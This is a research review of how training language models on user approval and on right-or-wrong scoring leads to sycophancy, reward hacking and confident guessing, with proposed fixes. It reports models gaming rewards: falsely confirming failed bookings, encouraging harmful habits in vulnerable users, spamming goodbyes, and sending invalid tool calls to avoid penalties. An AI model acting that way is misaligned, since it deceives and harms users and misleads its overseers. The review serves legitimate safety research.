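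Suppose a prompt contains a false belief. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with it and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy gives each response its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$, so the new rate of agreement is the old model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Because $Z$ is the old model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the old rate of agreement leaves a covariance:

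$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if agreement tends to occur together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the old model's responses. In that case, training makes the model more sycophantic. If the old model agrees with probability $p$, the change can also be written as

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

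where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the rest.

In an invented case, 65% of users approve of any response that agrees with a false belief, and 60% approve of any response that corrects it. The table shows how often the model agrees with the belief after training from two starting points.

| | Agreed 30% of the time before | Agreed 1% of the time before |
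|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | 54% | 2.7% |
| $\beta$ = 0.02 | 84% | 11% |

Users' approval differs by only five points throughout. With a weaker penalty, that difference is enough to turn a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. The second column changes much less because of the factor $p(1-p)$. A model that is already nearly certain to correct a mistake produces few agreeing responses for the reward to reinforce.

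Under a strong penalty, whether the model agrees more or less often after training depends only on whether agreement or correction has the higher average reward. Under a weak penalty, a few very popular responses can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose all corrections have 60% approval, while 90% of agreeing responses have 50% approval and the other 10%, which are particularly charming, have 95%. Agreement then averages 54.5% approval, less than correction. If the model initially agrees 30% of the time, that rate falls to 29% under the strong penalty ($\beta$ = 1) but rises to 61% under the weak one ($\beta$ = 0.1), with nearly all of the agreement in the charming form. A developer who compared only average ratings would wrongly expect training under the weak penalty to reduce sycophancy.

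Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. For factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an ordinary model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing the number of responses, which strengthens the optimisation, made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement. On the others, which were the majority, sycophancy decreased and the answers became more truthful.

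These reward models had learned from comparisons, as most do, but the covariance formula holds for any reward, including one learned from single votes. The paper's account of how biased raters produce a biased reward, however, does not apply to single votes. With comparisons, the reward favours agreement if the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response are positive. A few pairs in which raters strongly reject agreement can therefore outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is negative.

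With single votes, a reward model that has learned the share of thumbs-up exactly will score agreeing answers higher than other answers, on average, by just the difference in their approval rates. This formula doesn't apply directly to methods such as KTO, which have a different best policy. A fully optimised KTO policy can go further and always give the answer that most raters prefer.

One correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right amount prevents sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the first invented case, that amount would be 0.05, the size of the gap in approval. However, the training program must detect both the false belief and the agreement with it, and it cannot identify either from the votes.

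Single votes may also have a stronger bias towards agreement than comparisons by paid annotators. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour agreement partly out of politeness towards the user and partly because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when users rate responses to their own prompts, so they predict more sycophancy from these ratings than from those of independent raters. They haven't tested this. Nearly every thumbs vote in a chatbot comes from the person who asked the question. The 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users fits the prediction, but votes were only one of the causes of the flattery.

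## What happened when models were trained on users' ratings?

Shapira and colleagues predicted that models would become especially agreeable if trained on users' ratings of replies to the users' own prompts. Few developers have published the results of trying this. The most detailed account comes from Meta, which trained a chatbot on heart reactions. OpenAI has described a ChatGPT update that went wrong after the company added thumbs votes to its training, and academic researchers have run a more extreme version of the experiment using approval from simulated users.

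### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million replies, labelling those without a heart as 0. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts better predicted whether a user would come back. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

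People tended to give hearts to encouraging messages, friendly goodbyes and factual answers they believed were correct. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. But the model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

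Training on single replies instead of pairs was probably not the main weakness. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues kept one reply from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons and labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on the full pairs.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models: one for hearts, one for helpfulness as annotators judged it, and one for safety. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The versions differed only in how much weight the hearts reward model received.

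| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts. The true intervals are therefore probably wider,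 and the moderate version's gain may be chance.

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. If Meta didn't rescale them, the usual formula for reward models trained on comparisons predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time ($\sigma(1.53-1.28)=0.56$). Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and they attribute the drop in helpfulness to dividing a fixed amount of training between more goals. Hearts did conflict with safety, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal and the reward model for hearts therefore gave low scores even to justified refusals.

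The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the accuracy of the new versions' answers changed.

The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, meaning it raised the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. It overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it replied with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart, since people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then produced goodbyes in conversations that weren't over. Both versions trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues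 suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

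OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written rules, and are liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory, which carries information between conversations. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

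Changes that each pass a test alone can fail when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.12 higher. At $\beta$ = 0.1, training on the main reward alone multiplies the odds of the candid reply over the flattering one by 20. Adding one new signal reduces the factor to 6, and adding two reduces it to 1.8. With all three it is 0.55, so training favours the flattering reply.

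OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for GPT‑4o's flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that teams inside the company blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. These accounts don't give the weights assigned to the training signals or describe a test in which OpenAI removed one change at a time, so they don't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs votes.

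The version that OpenAI restored is evidence that the new reward wasn't the only cause of the sycophancy. That version was released in late March, before the reward was added in April, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. However, the March version may have learned from users' approval in some other way, since OpenAI's first statement described thumbs votes as a normal part of its training.

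### Why the tests didn't stop the update

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations of the chatbot's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. It compared the two groups' thumbs votes, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product.

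Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in this test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up, so more thumbs-up in the test couldn't show whether users were getting better advice or more flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to these concerns and later said that releasing the model was "the wrong call".

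Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. The complaints show that people who notice flattery may object to something that raises average ratings. They came from the most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked the new version.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

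### What companies have disclosed since

Later reports about OpenAI mostly concern other kinds of user feedback. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day, and like thumbs votes, they recorded what people preferred. Early versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

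In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 flattered users less, and some found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A company can respond to users' approval through its design choices as well as through a reward in training.

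*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster form of training on user feedback at Cursor. The company releases a version of its coding model, Composer, turns users' responses into rewards and trains the model on them, sometimes releasing an improved version within about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. These signals still measure whether users accept the output, but a programmer who keeps an edit has often had a chance to run it.

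Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by sending an invalid request when a task was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

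Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real users are trying to get work done, and that each attempt alerts developers to a problem. This seems right for code that fails or a model that stops editing, but it is less convincing for flattery, which many users reward.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model almost entirely on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. In each round of training, the current model held conversations, simulated users judged them, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on those judgments.

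The simulated users were language models, in most cases Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, instructed to score each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They had tried asking for thumbs directly, but the simulated users were bad at following instructions to vote only occasionally. A thumbs-down therefore meant that a conversation had one of the lowest scores in its round, even if the score itself wasn't low.

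The experiment had four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, which always fails | Hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers and encourage it |
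| Politics | An opinion on a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking conversations are the most direct example of how approval can reward a false statement. The model sent a request to a booking tool and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather in New York.

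Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the original model gave almost none outside the advice setting. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A different training method, which used only the best-rated conversations, produced them too, so KTO itself was not the cause.

### The vulnerable 2%

Most people would probably not approve of a therapy chatbot that encouraged their drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

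Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. In another version, half of the users were vulnerable, but the model had no note that a user was gullible. The notes differed only in signs of the user's favourite colour, and the model still learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue.

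The researchers also gave both groups identical openings, so that the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the model can't reliably identify vulnerable users, it also behaves harmfully towards some of the others.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxic language barely moved in many cases, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they were the same as before training. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Meta's safety scores were also averages, so they might not reveal harm to a small group of users.

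### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to each round of training. Harmful behaviour decreased only slightly, even when this data made up 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, the model did better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but still encouraged harmful habits, so a developer relying on the tests would have missed the harm.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though it was given the error messages and told to treat hiding them as deception.

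The filter failed differently in the therapy setting. It recognised most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost every conversation. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the model learned from the replies that passed. If users rate a slightly indulgent reply above a firm one, training makes the model more indulgent, and continued training can make it more indulgent than any reply in the filtered data. Removing all the harmful examples may therefore not be enough if ratings of the acceptable ones still push the model towards harmful behaviour.

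### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

One objection is that the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward. Some of the settings were also unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, people who took the risky action always had a good experience.

The researchers reply that the simulation only has to be right about a few people. If some users reward harmful replies, a model could learn to target them, whatever the majority wants. Real users may reward such replies because they want their views confirmed, because the harm comes after they rate the reply, or because they can't see what the chatbot did. The researchers also point to the study by Wen and colleagues, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to real raters. They argue that paid raters should be harder to exploit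 than users because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater.

They add in the blog post that the number of examples may matter more than their share of the data. A language model can discuss Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Vulnerable users may also vote more often than others. If 2% of users voted ten times as often as everyone else, they would cast 17% of the votes.

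This reply is a good argument that such behaviour could develop, but it doesn't show how often it would. Real votes are rarer and less consistent than simulated ones, and developers usually train on other rewards at the same time. The booking result depends least on unusual users, because nobody can penalise a false confirmation they haven't discovered. The therapy result depends on people continuing to reward harmful advice, and testing that on real people with addictions would be unethical.

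### How the cases compare

In all three cases, the model got better at earning approval, and the problem was something the ratings didn't measure. The standard measures also gave too little warning. Meta's researchers found the repeated goodbyes by reading replies, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong while using the model.

The harm was much worse with simulated users. One likely reason is that their ratings supplied the whole reward, except in tests that added safety data. Meta gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3, alongside a total of 1.0 for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI also used several rewards, but it hasn't said how much weight it gave the thumbs ratings. The cases differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm the explanation. Williams and colleagues used a much smaller model and chose conversations in which they expected trouble.

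The cases also differ in what the model could learn about the user. The simulated users came with personal notes, and ChatGPT's memory can supply similar information. OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Little of this evidence concerns ordinary factual errors. A false booking confirmation is a confident error, but the model had received an error message and could have reported the truth. This differs from a model naming the wrong mountain because its training data left the answer uncertain.

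### Asking for feedback after the outcome

If people reward bad advice because they don't yet know its consequences, developers could ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they used a language model to simulate the user's decision and its result. They included that result in the simulated rater's input before collecting feedback. They call this hindsight simulation.

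In a simplified form, an immediate rating depends on what the user believes after reading the reply, while a later one depends on what is true:

$$V_{\text{now}}=\sum_s b(s\mid y)\,U(s),\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $U(s)$ is the value of the user's decision in that state, $b(s\mid y)$ is the probability the user assigns to $s$ after reading reply $y$, and $P(s)$ is the probability of $s$ in the simulator. A persuasive reply can change $b$ but not $P$.

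Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 0.8, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. None of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot claims that one does and the shopper is 95% sure this is true, the purchase seems worth 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71. An honest reply leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so immediate feedback favours the false claim. Once the shopper finds out that the television lacks 8K, the false claim is worth −1, so feedback given at that point favours the honest reply.

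The training used comparisons between two conversations rather than thumbs votes. In the shopping simulation, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with PPO on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of users' decisions was −0.71. With feedback given after users saw simulated outcomes, the rating was 0.41 and the value rose to 0.18. When the small chatbot model, rather than a much larger one, simulated the outcomes, the value was still 0.12.

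Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 200 people, with 100 people using each. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement and could ask the chatbot about product features and prices. They rated the chatbot after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

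| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two versions were almost the same, so a developer who collected votes at the end of each chat would have seen no reason to prefer either. The second ratings differed clearly between the versions. The task was simpler than a real conversation, because participants chose from fixed questions and got prepared answers, but the differences were large.

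Training on shopping also affected answers on other subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising made-up answers to factual questions fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training on hindsight feedback. The hindsight version also did better than the original model on another test of hallucination, meaning invented information.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rating can miss if it comes $N$ steps after the conversation. The error in the measured difference between two chatbots is at most

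$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards at each step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 for a rating given at once, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Advice about a pension would need a much longer wait than advice about a restaurant.

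OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that differs from feedback given once the outcome is known. Users of the flattering GPT-4o were more likely to come back the next day, so a reward for returning would have favoured it. Cursor's record of whether an edit stays in the code is closer to feedback based on the outcome, as is a traveller's rating on the day of the flight, when they would discover that a booking confirmation was false.

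Delaying feedback doesn't help with many factual questions, though. In the shopping experiments, the products' true features were on record, so later feedback could reflect whether the purchase met the requirement. But a simulator that is also wrong about Africa's mountains could confirm the false Mount Meru answer, and the user may never find out.

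## Why does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing, and what corrects it?

Suppose a developer checks every response against an answer key. The Mount Meru answer now earns 0, but so does "I don't know", since neither matches the key. A model that isn't sure loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, makes this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. The paper traces many false statements to pretraining and uses the scoring argument to explain why later training doesn't remove them. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has about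 a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score below a fair response that contains invented facts.

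In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer the same 60 correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right, so right-or-wrong scoring ranks the second model higher, 64 to 60.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 1 point off per error | Score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
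| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bold model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, the bold model ranks first with 36 errors. Taking points off for errors reverses the order. If an error costs $\lambda$ points, an answer earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the penalty must be

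$$\lambda=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, as some human exams do. If the penalty is unstated, either a cautious model or a bold one could score best, depending on which penalty the graders chose. Stating it lets the same model score best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right is high enough and abstaining otherwise. The researchers call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a numerical confidence.

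Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much benchmark scoring has changed any particular model. But a correctness reward in training scores answers the same way these benchmarks do, so the argument applies directly to training.

### When the score is a thumbs-up

A similar threshold exists for human approval. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of users who give a thumbs-up to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If users approve of right answers more often than wrong ones, answering earns more approval than abstaining when

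$$pa+(1-p)b>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

A correctness reward is the case $a=1$ and $b=c=0$. The table compares it with some invented approval rates.

| | Right ($a$) | Wrong ($b$) | Abstention ($c$) | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Users miss most errors | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No minimum: always answer |
| Users catch most errors | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 29% |
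| Users catch errors and welcome abstentions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 71% |

When users miss most errors, the formula gives a threshold of −67%, so even an answer with no chance of being right earns more approval than "I don't know". These votes encourage guessing more strongly than an answer key does, because under the key an answer that is sure to be wrong scores the same as an abstention. When users catch most errors, their votes discourage wild guesses, unlike the key.

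Which case applies depends on the sign of $c-b$. Raters' dislike of refusals suggests that $c$ is often smaller than $b$ on questions they can't check. On questions they can check, $b$ should be much lower. A developer who trains on all these votes together therefore teaches the model different thresholds for different topics, without having chosen any of them.

### What correctness rewards do to abstention

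Right-or-wrong scoring teaches a model the habit of answering, because a guess scores points in training whenever it is right. The model carries this habit over to new questions, where it can't reuse the right answers it learned in training. This is consistent with the formula introduced earlier for the best policy under a drift penalty, which describes questions on which training has found the right answer. On those questions, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, and the right answer gains probability from both.

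Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this habit affects models' responses to unanswerable questions. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

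After training, all four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. On a harder set, one model abstained on 1% of the questions, another on 2%, and the other two on none.

The researchers made that harder set by having another language model, o3-mini, remove or blur a necessary detail in ordinary problems. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver is told the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so it has many solutions. A model trained in the usual way assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

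Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The correctness reward was still binary, but abstaining could now be the correct response. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, and on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions instead of 9%. The smallest model barely changed at 10%, and learned to abstain only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

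Accuracy on answerable problems fell slightly, for example from 90% to 85% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though it fell by up to ten points on a small set of competition problems. Part of the drop may come from bad labels, because a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems didn't meet the standard for unanswerable questions. Because the answerable tests were all mathematics, we also can't tell from the 99% figure whether the model had learned to recognise unanswerable factual questions or just to decline factual questions in general.

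A question without an answer also differs from one whose answer the model doesn't know. The question about Africa's second-highest mountain is complete, so a model would not find a gap in it by reasoning about its wording.

### Three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a right answer to an ordinary factual question, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence.

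The researchers trained two models with GRPO, which scores each response against the average of its group. Suppose two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. With a right-or-wrong reward of 1 or 0, the average is 0.25, and wrong answers and abstentions both fall 0.25 below it. With the three-valued reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the average is −0.25, so abstentions are 0.25 above it and wrong answers 0.75 below. If a group has no right answers, a model learns nothing from it under right-or-wrong scoring, but the three-valued reward still favours abstaining.

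The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model given retrieved documents and tested on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A language model labelled each response by comparing it with the known answer, so the labels record correctness.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

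Right-or-wrong training reduced errors here because the model became better at using the documents, but it also removed nearly all abstentions. Without documents, the same model's error rate, averaged over four question sets, rose from 53% to 63% with the right-or-wrong reward and fell to 21% with the three-valued one. The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by about one point compared with the untrained model.

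On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The model trained with right-or-wrong rewards gave a wrong answer nearly every time. Although training included no mathematics, the caution also carried over to GSM8K, where errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

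Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or 0.5 instead of 0, which correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 25% and 75%. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, errors on CRAG fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. The researchers conclude that 0 is the best value, but they scored the models with abstentions worth 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The right reward depends on how much worse an error is than no answer, which training can't determine.

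Wei and colleagues found that a more elaborate reward lowered the overall score. They labelled a question as beyond the model's knowledge if 256 attempts before training were all wrong, and then rewarded abstention on it. They suggest that the score fell because the labels went out of date as the model improved. *CalibraRL* (2026) avoids fixed labels by estimating the model's reliability from the right and wrong answers in each new group of responses. The reward for abstaining is higher on questions where most of the current answers are wrong.

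### How a penalty can lose its effect

A fixed penalty for wrong answers gives a model one confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and someone doing a pub quiz may want different thresholds. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained one model on many thresholds by stating a random one in each prompt and setting the penalty to match. The model behaved almost the same at all of them. Its designers attributed this to noise from so many thresholds, while other researchers argued that a single model might lack the capacity to learn them all.

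He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler cause in how GRPO rescales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If half of a group's answers are wrong and half abstain, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, which GRPO rescales to −1 and 1. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0, which also become −1 and 1. The size of the penalty cancels out in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups in training had only one or two.

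He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties then made training unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards for a threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 90%, for example, the rewards for right and wrong answers started at 1 and −9 and ended at 0.1 and −0.9. Scaling both rewards by the same factor doesn't change the threshold.

As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. On difficult mathematics, the model responded smoothly to thresholds one percentage point apart.

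An average accuracy of 81% still falls short of a 90% threshold, and the shortfall was much larger for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about such facts, accuracy averaged 38 points below the stated threshold, which implies that only about 8% of the answers the model gave were right. The penalty sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model must also be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

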